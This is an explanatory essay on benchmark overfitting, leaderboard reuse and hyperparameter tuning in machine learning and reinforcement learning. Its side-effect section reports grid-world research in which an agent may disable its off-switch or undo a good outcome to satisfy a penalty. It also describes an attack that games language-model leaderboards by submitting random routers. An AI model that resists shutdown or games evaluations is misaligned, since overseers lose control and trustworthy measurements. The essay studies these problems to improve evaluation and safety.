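One popular explanation, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers informally follow the Ladder and react only to clear records. A research group tries many variants, drops the failures and publishes a winner, and other groups start from there. Later researchers then learn mostly which models set records on the test. ImageNet accuracy rose from AlexNet's 56.5% to 82.9% for the best model that Recht and colleagues tested. There can have been at most 26 improvements of a full point in that range, even if people tried thousands of models. With so few clear records, researchers can learn little about the peculiarities of individual test images.

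Another explanation is that the models are so similar that luck creates only small gaps between their scores. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on a test of 10,000 items. If they make their mistakes independently, they will differ on 32% of the items, and the gap between their scores will have a standard deviation of 0.57 points. If they share most of their mistakes and differ on only 8% of the items, the standard deviation falls to 0.28 points, which halves the advantage a model can gain by luck. Similarity also blocks the boosting attack, which works by pooling many independent guesses. Recht and colleagues found that neural networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10. They also argue that standard practice produces only a narrow range of models, since researchers train nearly all of them on the same data with similar algorithms and discard any that fit the training data poorly.

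Having many classes may also help. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* notes that theoretical work has found a test with many classes harder to overfit through reuse. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only one time in a thousand on ImageNet, so the scores of random guesses reveal far less about ImageNet's labels.

These explanations were proposed after the fact, and the experiments don't show which is right. Recht and colleagues say so about the first two. The difference matters because the explanations cover different cases. If the protection comes mainly from similarity between models, a search program that tries very different methods loses it. If it comes from ignoring small gains, someone who tunes for small gains loses it, even when all the models are alike.

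### Hardt's position

Hardt makes the broader argument in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet even though statisticians advised keeping them locked away. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they should have failed by the standard theory but drove a decade of progress.

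The essay argues that a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but that the ranking of models carries over much better, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet and from ImageNet to many other datasets. In the most demanding test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

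This is a strong defence of using benchmarks to choose between methods, but not of the scores themselves. Koyejo makes the same distinction in *Compass and certificate*, arguing that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. In the vase example, the designer claimed that the penalty prevents side effects, and a stable ranking of penalties would not make that true.

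*Quanta Magazine*'s interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), sums up his view of current benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". The essay gives three reasons for the problems, all related to language models.

The first problem is that developers train language models on huge collections of web text, and outsiders don't know how much of each model's training was relevant to a given test. A worse model may outscore a better one because it had more of that training. This problem is closer to contamination than to hidden tuning, but it distorts rankings as well as scores. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it.

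The second is that a language model can attempt almost any task, so modern benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. Hardt argues that every method of combining them has defects. Suppose two models are ranked by their average place on two tasks. Model A beats B on the first, B beats A on the second, and they tie. Now add a weak model C that places between them on the first task and last on the second. A's places are now first and second, while B's are third and first, so A leads even though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way, and that rankings depend more on such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied. Hardt writes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet period do not extend to these benchmarks.

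The last reason is that people are running out of ways to mark the work of models that outperform them. Other models can act as judges, but they favour their own output. Statistical corrections for this bias exist, but when the model being judged is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

### Many ways to be best

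Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, challenge the idea that researchers protect themselves by reacting only to clear records. That argument assumes a single ranking, but developers now compare language models on many tasks, on safety criteria and on cost, and users weight these differently. A model that ranks far from the top overall may be the best available for someone who mostly wants translation.

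Allouah and Duchi illustrate this with three models and two criteria. The numbers are losses, so lower is better:

| Submission | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Equal weights | Criterion 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

On a leaderboard with equal weights, the second model sets a record and the third does not, so the Ladder would reveal nothing about the third. But a user who cares only about the second criterion needs to know that the third model's loss on it is 0.1. To serve that user, the leaderboard must publish something about every submission, and developers can then use each result to fit their next model to the test items.

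The leaks grow faster when users can choose the weights more freely. With a margin of 0.05, a single ranking allows 20 new records, while ten criteria that users can consult only one at a time allow about 200 in total. When users can mix the criteria in any proportions, the number of models that can each become best for some user grows exponentially with the number of criteria, because each model can make a different trade-off among them.

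The main theorem gives the required test size. Let k be the number of submissions, and suppose the leaderboard must report the best score so far, to a fixed accuracy, for any weighting of the criteria a user requests. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed grows like log k, just as it does for models chosen in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows like √k, as it would if the leaderboard had to answer every adaptive question accurately. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million multiplies log k by 1.5 and √k by 10. Since log k is small even for very large k, the faster growth doesn't require a huge number of criteria, though the theorem leaves the constant unspecified.

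In the proof, an attacker builds each submission so that its scores are certain to be the best under one particular weighting and shift slightly with the answer to any question the attacker chooses about the test items. The new best score on the leaderboard then reveals the answer. Fixing all the weightings in advance doesn't prevent this. Neither does hiding the scores and naming only the winner, because an attacker can enter pairs of models and narrow down the answer from which of them wins. Allouah and Duchi also propose a defence, the Frontier Ladder, which publishes noisy scores only for models that clearly improve on the rest under some weighting. It achieves the log k growth when there are few criteria, but no algorithm can avoid √k growth when there are many.

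### Attacks on language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved copies of four real benchmarks. HELM Capabilities, HELM Lite, LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard each score language models on between five and ten groups of tasks. The attack is a version of the boosting attack and requires no training:

1. Pick two good models that tend to fail on different questions. For HELM Capabilities these were xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3.
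2. Build thousands of routers, each of which sends every question to one of the two models at random. The saved results already show how each model did on each question, so scoring a router costs almost nothing.
3. Submit the routers and keep those that the leaderboard's feedback shows to be promising.
4. Build a final router that sends each question wherever most of the kept routers sent it.

The attacker got one of two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard published a router's score only if it set a new overall record. With Pareto feedback, it published a router's scores on each group of tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials per benchmark, each with a new random split of the questions into a reused set, which produced the attacker's scores, and a held-back set. The score gap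 is the largest difference during a trial between the published best score and the best score on the held-back set, and they report its 90th percentile across trials. A false winner is a final router that beat every real model on the reused set but not on the held-back set.

| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
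| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the held-back questions in any trial. On HELM Capabilities, the final router under Pareto feedback had an average rank of 1.3 against 68 real models on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-back ones. So the attack changed the ranking as well as the scores, and Hardt's defence relies on the ranking.

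The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite. Hardly any of the 32,765 random routers set a record under scalar feedback, so the attacker learned almost nothing, whereas under Pareto feedback the leaderboard published the scores of about 13,000 of them. The two-point gap under scalar feedback must come mostly from chance differences between the two sets of questions, which shows that these scores are noisy even without an attack.

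The tests were also small. The attacker's scores were based on 204 to 2,721 questions, far fewer than the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues recommend, and luck would have affected the scores less on a larger test. Requiring a clear margin before publishing anything also reduced false winners. With a half-point margin on HELM Capabilities, they fell to 67% under Pareto feedback and 8% under scalar feedback, although larger margins can also hide real improvements.

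Submitting 30,000 random routers is not ordinary research, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. They regard the ImageNet results as sound but limited, because those results don't show what happens when developers draw on many separate task scores. The factors that may have protected ImageNet, such as the similarity of the models, might also protect benchmarks with many separate tasks. To find out, someone would have to trace which comparisons guided the design of later models, then check whether the gains persist on fresh questions from the same source. Developers rarely publish which comparisons guided their designs, and they have strong commercial reasons to care about their leaderboard rank.

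## The case that tuning must be counted as part of the method

Even when a score is accurate and holds up on fresh test items, part of it may come from the researcher's work rather than the method. Several researchers who study how reinforcement-learning experiments are run make this complaint about their own field. If an algorithm needs new settings in each environment, someone has to search for them, and the search passes information about that environment to the algorithm. These researchers want the score to reflect that search.

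Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, has many settings to get right. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) count three in Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989. They count 16 in DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that became known for playing Atari games, and 34 in Agent57, an Atari agent from 2020.

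### Tune and report

Jordan and colleagues call the usual procedure tune-and-report. A researcher tries many settings in an environment, keeps the best, runs it again with new random seeds and reports the average of the new runs. The new runs give a fair estimate of how well that setting works, but they don't measure how hard it was to find. An algorithm whose hyperparameters include its whole policy would therefore get a perfect score.

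The procedure also makes results look more certain than they are. Researchers calculate the error bars from the new runs alone, which leaves out the luck involved in the search. A group that repeated the search as well might settle on a different setting and get a score well outside the published range. Researchers also have little incentive to make an algorithm easier to use, because one that works without tuning gets no more credit than one that took a thousand trials to reach the same score.

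Jordan and colleagues propose testing only "complete" algorithms, which need only basic facts about the environment from the user, such as how many actions are available. To make an algorithm complete, its designer must write a rule for choosing every setting. The rule can be a formula, or a tuning program that runs within the algorithm's own time allowance. They used the simplest rule, which draws each setting at random from a fixed range at the start of every run. The average score then depends on how often the algorithm works without tuning.

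They tested 11 algorithms this way on 15 small environments, running each pairing 10,000 times. To make scores comparable across environments, they converted each score into the share of a reference algorithm's runs that it beat. They then set the weight of each environment by solving a game in which one player picks an algorithm and an opponent picks the environment and reference algorithm that give it the lowest score. This way, an algorithm can't rank higher just because the test set contains many tasks it is good at.

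With good settings, all 11 algorithms performed almost as well as possible, so a conventional comparison would have shown little difference between them. With random settings, the three versions that adjust their own learning rate scored highest, at 0.46, 0.44 and 0.16. PPO, one of the most widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, came last with 0.05.

PPO's last place means little, because even 10,000 runs were not enough to separate the algorithms ranked third to eleventh. The scores also depend on the ranges from which Jordan and colleagues drew the settings. A narrow range around values known to work would raise any algorithm's score, so a researcher could still use knowledge of the environments to choose the ranges. But the ranges are written down, so readers can question them.

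### One setting for every environment

Few practitioners choose settings at random. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead whether any single setting of an algorithm works well in a whole group of environments. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm with every candidate setting in every environment, a few times each.
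2. Convert the scores to a common scale from 0 to 1. A run's new score is the share of all runs in that environment, by any algorithm with any setting, that did worse.
3. Average each setting's scores over the environments and keep the one setting with the highest average.
4. Run that setting many more times in every environment and report those results.

They compared four algorithms on six small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart and landing a spacecraft. DeepQ, a close variant of DQN, looked reliable when they tuned it separately for each task. When they had to choose one setting for all six tasks, it did worse than random actions on two of them, CliffWorld and Lunar Lander. The overall ranking of the four algorithms stayed the same, but the result would matter a lot to a reader planning to use DeepQ on a seventh task. Across the four algorithms, switching to a single setting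 sometimes lowered performance by almost 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale.

Patterson and colleagues also used the benchmark to examine a disputed question about DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots that explores by adding random noise to its movements. Some researchers had thought DDPG explores better when the noise at each step is correlated with the noise at the step before. With one setting for all 28 tasks in a standard collection, Patterson and colleagues found no meaningful difference between correlated and independent noise. They suggest that earlier studies may have disagreed because of too few runs, default settings or the choice of tasks.

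To find out how often tuning separately in each environment leads to a wrong claim, they ran each of the four algorithms 250 times with every setting on every task and treated the resulting order as the truth. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers, and counted how many reported the algorithms in the wrong order. Three of the six tasks gave these error rates:

| Runs per setting | Acrobot | CliffWorld | Lunar Lander |
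|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 54% | 16% |
| 10 | 31% | 19% | 7% |
| 30 | 22% | 14% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

A paper that ranks four algorithms using three runs per setting will get the order wrong about half the time on Acrobot or CliffWorld, though this is much better than guessing, since there are 24 possible orders. The main problem is that runs with identical settings can score very differently. When Patterson and colleagues ran DQN with its default settings on the pole task, about 70% of runs scored around 20 and the rest around 250. The average of three such runs will be about 20 a third of the time and above 170 about a fifth of the time. A researcher who compares dozens of settings on three runs each will often pick one that scored well by luck.

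The cross-environment benchmark, also with three tuning runs per setting, gave the right order in all 10,000 simulated papers. This was easier to get right because the benchmark needed only one overall order for the six tasks together, and its conclusions about individual tasks were less consistent. It also ran the chosen settings 250 times before comparing them, but still used less computing time (1,762 hours) than separate tuning with ten runs per setting (2,208 hours).

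With this benchmark, researchers still choose the setting on the environments where they report the score. Requiring one setting for all six tasks reduces fitting to any one task but does not eliminate it. When Patterson and colleagues chose the setting on two of the tasks and tested it on all six, the algorithms' ranking varied widely from one simulated paper to the next, even with 100 runs per setting.

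### How much of a score comes from tuning

Adkins and colleagues turn the gap between separate tuning and a single setting into a measure, which they call hyperparameter sensitivity. They first rescale the scores in each environment so that 0 is the 5th percentile of everything observed there and 1 is the 95th. Then:

sensitivity = (average over environments of the best score in each) − (best average score of any single setting)

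Suppose an algorithm has two possible settings and researchers test it in two environments:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Best in each | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

If the researchers tuned separately for each environment, they would use A in the first and B in the second, and report 0.85. If they used either setting in both, they would get 0.60. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.25, which is the part of the score that depends on someone knowing which environment the agent is in.

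Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and six variants that rescale some of the numbers PPO works with. Many researchers believed that such rescaling makes an algorithm easier to tune. The experiment tested each of the seven algorithms with 625 combinations of four hyperparameters on five simulated-robot tasks, with 200 runs per combination on each task, or over 4.3 million runs in total.

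Three of the add-ons rescale the advantage, which is PPO's estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. All three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. The one that standardises advantages within each small batch of data raised the tuned score more than the sensitivity, but the two that divide advantages by the spread of recent returns raised sensitivity more. Since the score with a single setting is the tuned score minus the sensitivity, these two made PPO worse for anyone who wanted one setting for all five tasks. In a conventional comparison, they would have looked like improvements. None of the six add-ons clearly raised the tuned score while lowering sensitivity.

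The sensitivity measure depends on which environments researchers include, and Adkins and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by adding easy ones. If settings A and B both scored 1.0 in a third environment, the tuned average would rise to 0.90 and the single-setting average to 0.73. Sensitivity would fall from 0.25 to 0.17, even though the algorithm had not changed.

Sensitivity also doesn't distinguish an algorithm with one delicate setting from one with a dozen, so Adkins and colleagues count how many hyperparameters someone must retune in each environment to get 95% of the fully tuned score. For some versions of PPO, performance levelled off after they tuned three of the four hyperparameters, while for others it kept rising with each one.

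### Tuning on the reported seeds

A researcher who works in a single environment can still fit the settings to particular random seeds, which in reinforcement learning often determine the agent's starting position as well as the network's initial parameters. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that researchers rarely report which seeds they used for tuning, so readers can't tell whether the published runs used the same ones.

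To see how much this matters, they tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task in which an agent swings up a two-part arm, and then ran the chosen settings on ten new seeds. They used random search and two more elaborate tuning programs. DEHB tries many settings in short runs and continues with the promising ones, while PB2 trains several agents at once and can change their settings along the way. The scores are costs, so lower is better:

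| Tuning program | Tuning seeds | Cost on tuning seeds | Cost on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| PB2 | 1 | 305 | 354 |
| PB2 | 5 | 229 | 472 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 5 | 89 | 117 |

DEHB was the best of the three on the tuning seeds. On new seeds, its settings did more than four times worse than on the tuning seeds and fell far behind those from random search. It seems to have found settings that suited the particular seeds used for tuning. Using more tuning seeds did not reliably solve the problem. The new-seed results varied a lot from one search to the next, so small differences in the last column mean little, but the gap between DEHB's two columns is too large to dismiss.

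This can distort comparisons between methods. If researchers evaluate their own method on the seeds they tuned it on, and a rival method on new seeds, their method will look better than it is. Eimer and colleagues recommend keeping separate seeds for tuning and testing, publishing both sets, and giving every method in a comparison the same tuning budget.

They recommend tuning as many hyperparameters as possible, with a program instead of by hand. On three video games, the tuning program DEHB, with 64 full training runs, found settings that did slightly better overall on new seeds than published settings whose search had taken 810 runs. A program with a stated budget also solves much of the accounting problem, because other researchers can see how large the search was and repeat it.

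### Tuning over a whole lifetime

Some agents, such as one controlling a water treatment plant, are meant to keep learning for as long as they operate. Researchers usually tune such agents by running every candidate setting for the full length of the experiment and reporting the best. No plant operator could do this, since it would mean running the plant for years, then going back to the start to try another setting. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the practice has held the field back. They propose tuning on only the first k percent of the agent's lifetime, then fixing the settings and running the agent for its full lifetime.

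They tried this with DQN on two tasks that lasted 10 million steps, using 100,000 steps (1%) for tuning. In one task the agent catches falling objects, and two of its inputs swap places every 10,000 steps. In the other it balances a pole indefinitely, and the environment never changes. On both tasks the agent learned quickly and then its performance collapsed, so changes in the environment cannot be the whole explanation.

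Short trials seem to favour settings that learn fast, whether or not they remain stable. When Mesbahi and colleagues tuned an agent on 1% of its lifetime in the catching task, the chosen learning rate was ten times as high as when they tuned on all of it. On the pole task, the agent tuned on 1% explored with 1% of its actions instead of 10%. Performance generally improved as they used more of the lifetime for tuning.

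The pattern also appeared with SAC, an algorithm for continuous movement. After tuning on 1% of an experiment in which a four-legged robot first walks and then has to run, SAC learned to walk faster than with its default settings but learned almost nothing once the task switched to running. These experiments are all simulations, mostly small ones, but they show that an algorithm can score far higher with lifetime tuning than when its operator has to choose the settings early.

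### What each extra setting costs

In *Position*, Tang and Zhang try to quantify how much data tuning requires. If a researcher tries three values for each of m settings, there are 3ᵐ combinations. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, every combination can use the same training and validation data. The data needed to choose safely among them grows with the logarithm of their number, m × log 3, so each extra setting adds the same small amount.

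A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data, and agents with different settings act differently and see different things, so one agent's experience is not a fair test of another's settings. With four settings there are 81 combinations, and a budget of 81,000 episodes (complete attempts at the task) leaves 1,000 for each. Tang and Zhang proved that tuning programs cannot do much better than this in the worst case. With the same budget, a program that knows nothing about the algorithm's inner workings cannot guarantee better than even odds of matching what the best combination would achieve in 2,000 episodes. It can't safely drop combinations that start badly, because one of them might later overtake the rest. The number of episodes needed therefore grows exponentially with the number of settings.

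Real algorithms are usually easier to tune. Eimer and colleagues found that algorithms tended to learn quickly with good settings and fail early with bad ones, and that performance mostly changed smoothly as they varied a setting. Their tuning programs often found settings that worked well on the tuning seeds with a budget of only ten full training runs, even with 11 hyperparameters to choose. Exponential compute is therefore a poor estimate of what a typical search needs. But the worry has some practical basis, because in experiments by Mesbahi and colleagues, the settings that looked best after 1% of a lifetime were often bad choices for the rest of it.

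Tang and Zhang then compared three related algorithms on five simulated-robot tasks. For each algorithm, they multiplied the number of episodes it needed by the number of combinations of settings in its search. GRPO, a simplified relative of PPO, had two settings and 9 combinations. Plain PPO had three settings and 27 combinations. PPO with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a refinement that adds a fourth setting, had 81 combinations.

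When tuning was not counted, PPO with GAE ranked first and plain PPO second. When tuning was counted, plain PPO ranked first, because the version with GAE would have had to learn three times as fast to tie with it. GRPO ranked last both times, despite having the fewest settings, and on two tasks it never reached the required score.

The penalty for tuning depends on how many values researchers try for each setting. If they had tried two values for the GAE setting instead of three, there would have been 54 combinations instead of 81, and the version with GAE would have needed a third less improvement to justify using it. A researcher could lower the penalty by finding out informally which values work and then listing fewer of them.

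### Penalties for side effects

In AI safety research, the same issue affects side-effect penalties like the one in the vase example. The designer has to choose both the penalty's weight and a baseline, the state of the world with which to compare the agent's effects.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and four colleagues at DeepMind measure an agent's effect by which states it can still reach. Their penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. The penalty is larger for pushing a box into a corner than for pushing it along a corridor, because a box in a corner can never move again, so the agent can no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere.

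The researchers compared three baselines for the penalty in small grid worlds, most of which they had designed to expose particular failures. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the world as it had been. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. When the baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted, several versions of the penalty led it to save the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. The third baseline, stepwise inaction, avoided both failures. It compares the world with what it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

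The researchers tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, for each version of the penalty in each world, and published the results for the weight with the best average on the hidden performance function. Those results don't show how much the weight could change before a penalty stopped working, or whether one weight would have worked in every world.

This procedure makes the failures more convincing than the successes. For example, one simpler penalty measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. In the box world it scored zero with every baseline, even at the best of eight weights, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failure. When a penalty succeeded, it had the benefit of a weight chosen for that world, using a score that users elsewhere would not have.

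Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, came closer to the standard that the methodologists ask for. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra goals, which the researchers generated at random. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue each goal after acting with how well it could pursue it after doing nothing. Its reward becomes:

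task reward − λ × (total change in ability, up or down) / (total ability after doing nothing)

They used the same weight, λ = 0.67, in all five of their grid worlds, and also varied it to see where the method failed. The upper limit follows from the formula. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer pursue any of its extra goals. The fraction is then 1, so reaching the goal is worth 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, the agent never finishes by reaching the goal. Small values of λ brought the side effect back in a world where the agent could push a crate into a corner. The working range in that world therefore began above 0 and ended no higher than 1.

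The limit is 1 because the task reward was 1. Turner and colleagues proved that λ has to grow in proportion to the task rewards, as the weight did between the two rooms of the vase example. Dividing by total ability makes the penalty insensitive to the scale of the extra goals, but the designer still has to match the weight to the scale of the task rewards.

One version of the method, which learned by trial and error without a model of its surroundings, had no weight λ that worked in all five worlds. In a world that tested whether the agent would let itself be switched off, it left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, but with λ that high it would never reach the goal in the crate world. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world passed all five tests with λ at 0.67.

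Even the fixed settings may have been influenced by the test worlds. The discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, was 0.996 throughout. Turner and colleagues also published results for other values, and 0.996 performed best in the crate world.

Turner and colleagues gave relative reachability a weight of 0.2, to match the earlier results, and it passed three of the five tests. A different weight would not have helped it pass in the off-switch world, because it penalises only losses of reachability and an agent that disables its off-switch loses none. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. AUP's better results therefore probably came more from these two design choices than from its use of random goals.

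They also suggest that users set the weight by starting high and lowering it until the agent does its task. This procedure needs only the visible reward, so a designer could write it into the method. It would protect the vase in the first room of the earlier example, but not in the room where the detour is worth only 1, because there the short route becomes worthwhile before the detour does as the weight falls.

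Later work has reduced some of these choices. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to four tasks in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds, and found that a single random extra goal was enough to avoid many side effects. The weight λ still had to be chosen. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that λ is fixed for each implementation and proposes adjusting a weight of this kind while the system runs, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that can limit how often errors occur over the long run. This makes the choice of weight an explicit part of the method, but the system then needs a way to find out which outcomes were undesirable.

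### Does the charge favour old algorithms?

Counting tuning trials against an algorithm may be unfair to new algorithms. After years of use, people know which settings of an old algorithm work, but the inventor of a new one has to find out. If every trial counts, the new algorithm could look worse simply because fewer people have used it.

The way researchers count tuning can make this worse. Tang and Zhang counted the tuning of three settings for plain PPO, but the standard version has 24, according to Adkins and colleagues. Many of PPO's usual values come from earlier experiments, which nobody counted. With three values per setting, counting all 24 would multiply PPO's training runs by about 280 billion instead of 27. Nobody would propose this, but any count has to start somewhere, and starting late favours algorithms with a long history.

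Jordan and colleagues argue that current practice is biased the other way, in favour of new algorithms, because tuning "hides the lack of knowledge required to use the algorithm". Inventors can tune a new algorithm until it works, and readers see only the final score. Under Jordan and colleagues' proposal, a better rule for choosing an algorithm's settings would count as a research contribution in itself, which would give inventors a way to offset the penalty for tuning.

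The experiments don't show a consistent advantage for old or simple algorithms. The top three algorithms in Jordan and colleagues' ranking were versions with an added mechanism for adjusting the learning rate. Mesbahi and colleagues found that several recent techniques for keeping a network able to learn did surprisingly well after tuning on only 1% of a lifetime. On the catching task, all of them except layer normalisation largely prevented DQN's collapse, but layer normalisation was the most reliable on the pole task. No technique was best on every task. Pulling the network's parameters back towards their initial values helped most in one large grid world, but made SAC worse on the walking and running task.

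Whether it is fair to count tuning against a new algorithm depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing an algorithm for a new task benefits from settings that already work, whoever found them, so an old algorithm's head start is a real advantage. But that head start is misleading to someone judging whether a new idea is promising. Publishing the tuned score and the single-setting score together would serve both readers. In the two-environment example, the inventor of a new algorithm could fairly report the tuned score of 0.85, as long as the single-setting score of 0.60 appeared next to it.

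## The case that fitting a system to its environment is legitimate

The operator of a single water treatment plant has little use for a score averaged over six unrelated tasks. They want a controller that works in their plant, and they will pay an engineer to adjust it there until it does. Most engineers would not find this suspicious.

Tuning a controller to one plant can support the claim that it works at that plant, provided the engineer measures its performance on days not used for tuning and the plant stays roughly the same afterwards. It gives very little support to the claim that the control method works in general, because an engineer would have to tune the controller again for the next plant. The problem arises when someone presents evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

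Defenders of tuning also object that tests that forbid it can make a capable system look incapable when they are badly configured. A good example to examine is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that launched in March 2026 with a strict rule against tuning. Its makers had relaxed the rule by September.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell, and nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, which build on one another. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

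The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a fairly efficient human tester finishes a level in h actions and the AI agent takes a, the agent scores (h/a)² for that level, so an agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25% and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third level counts three times as much as the first. An agent that plays the first three of six levels at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking or running code doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

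Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models through their developers' servers, and the last 55 are fully private, for a prize competition. The foundation deliberately gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones.

### What the foundation counts as overfitting

The foundation distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting happens when someone uses knowledge of particular games to build or configure a system, then tests it on those games. To show how far this can go, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves. Domain-specific overfitting happens when someone builds a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on thousands of imitations of them or writing suitable strategies into its harness. Such a system might do well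 on ARC-AGI-3 games it has never seen and still be no better at anything else.

To avoid both, the official leaderboard at first allowed no harness, and every model got the same short prompt and no tools. In March 2026 the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People who built harnesses could report their own scores on a separate community leaderboard, but the foundation does not verify those scores by default.

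The foundation supported its rule with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that a harness's gains on games its designers have seen do not carry over to unseen games.

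The experiment is good evidence that a harness can't be trusted on a new game until someone has tried it there, which is a weaker conclusion than the foundation's. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers worked with, and the harness carried over almost perfectly to one and not at all to the other. Someone deciding whether to use it would want to know how many of the remaining games it carried over to, but the foundation gives only these two examples.

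### Two settings and a tripled score

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Bigio and Sanders looked through its attempts and published their findings on 29 July in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

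GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each reply. The foundation's test software deleted that reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and its brief notes about them but not the reasoning behind them. It had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early discoveries too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

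OpenAI concluded that tests rarely measure a model in isolation. Its result makes the idea of a test without a harness hard to defend, because some software has to determine what the model remembers between moves. *When the harness decides success* (2026) explains that this matters so much in games like these because an agent may be unable to recover a fact it worked out during play, or saw only once, after the software drops it. The foundation had taken the TR87 result as a sign that its interface format was not holding models back. OpenAI's result undermines that conclusion, at least if the format includes what the interface lets a model remember.

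Even the foundation's limit on actions, which is meant to save money, can affect scores. It stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Because an agent has to finish each level to reach the next, one that needs six times the human number to understand the first level of a six-level game also loses the other 20/21 of the score, even if it would have played those levels well. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible because such a slow level would earn at most 4%, but that figure covers only the level where the agent is stopped.

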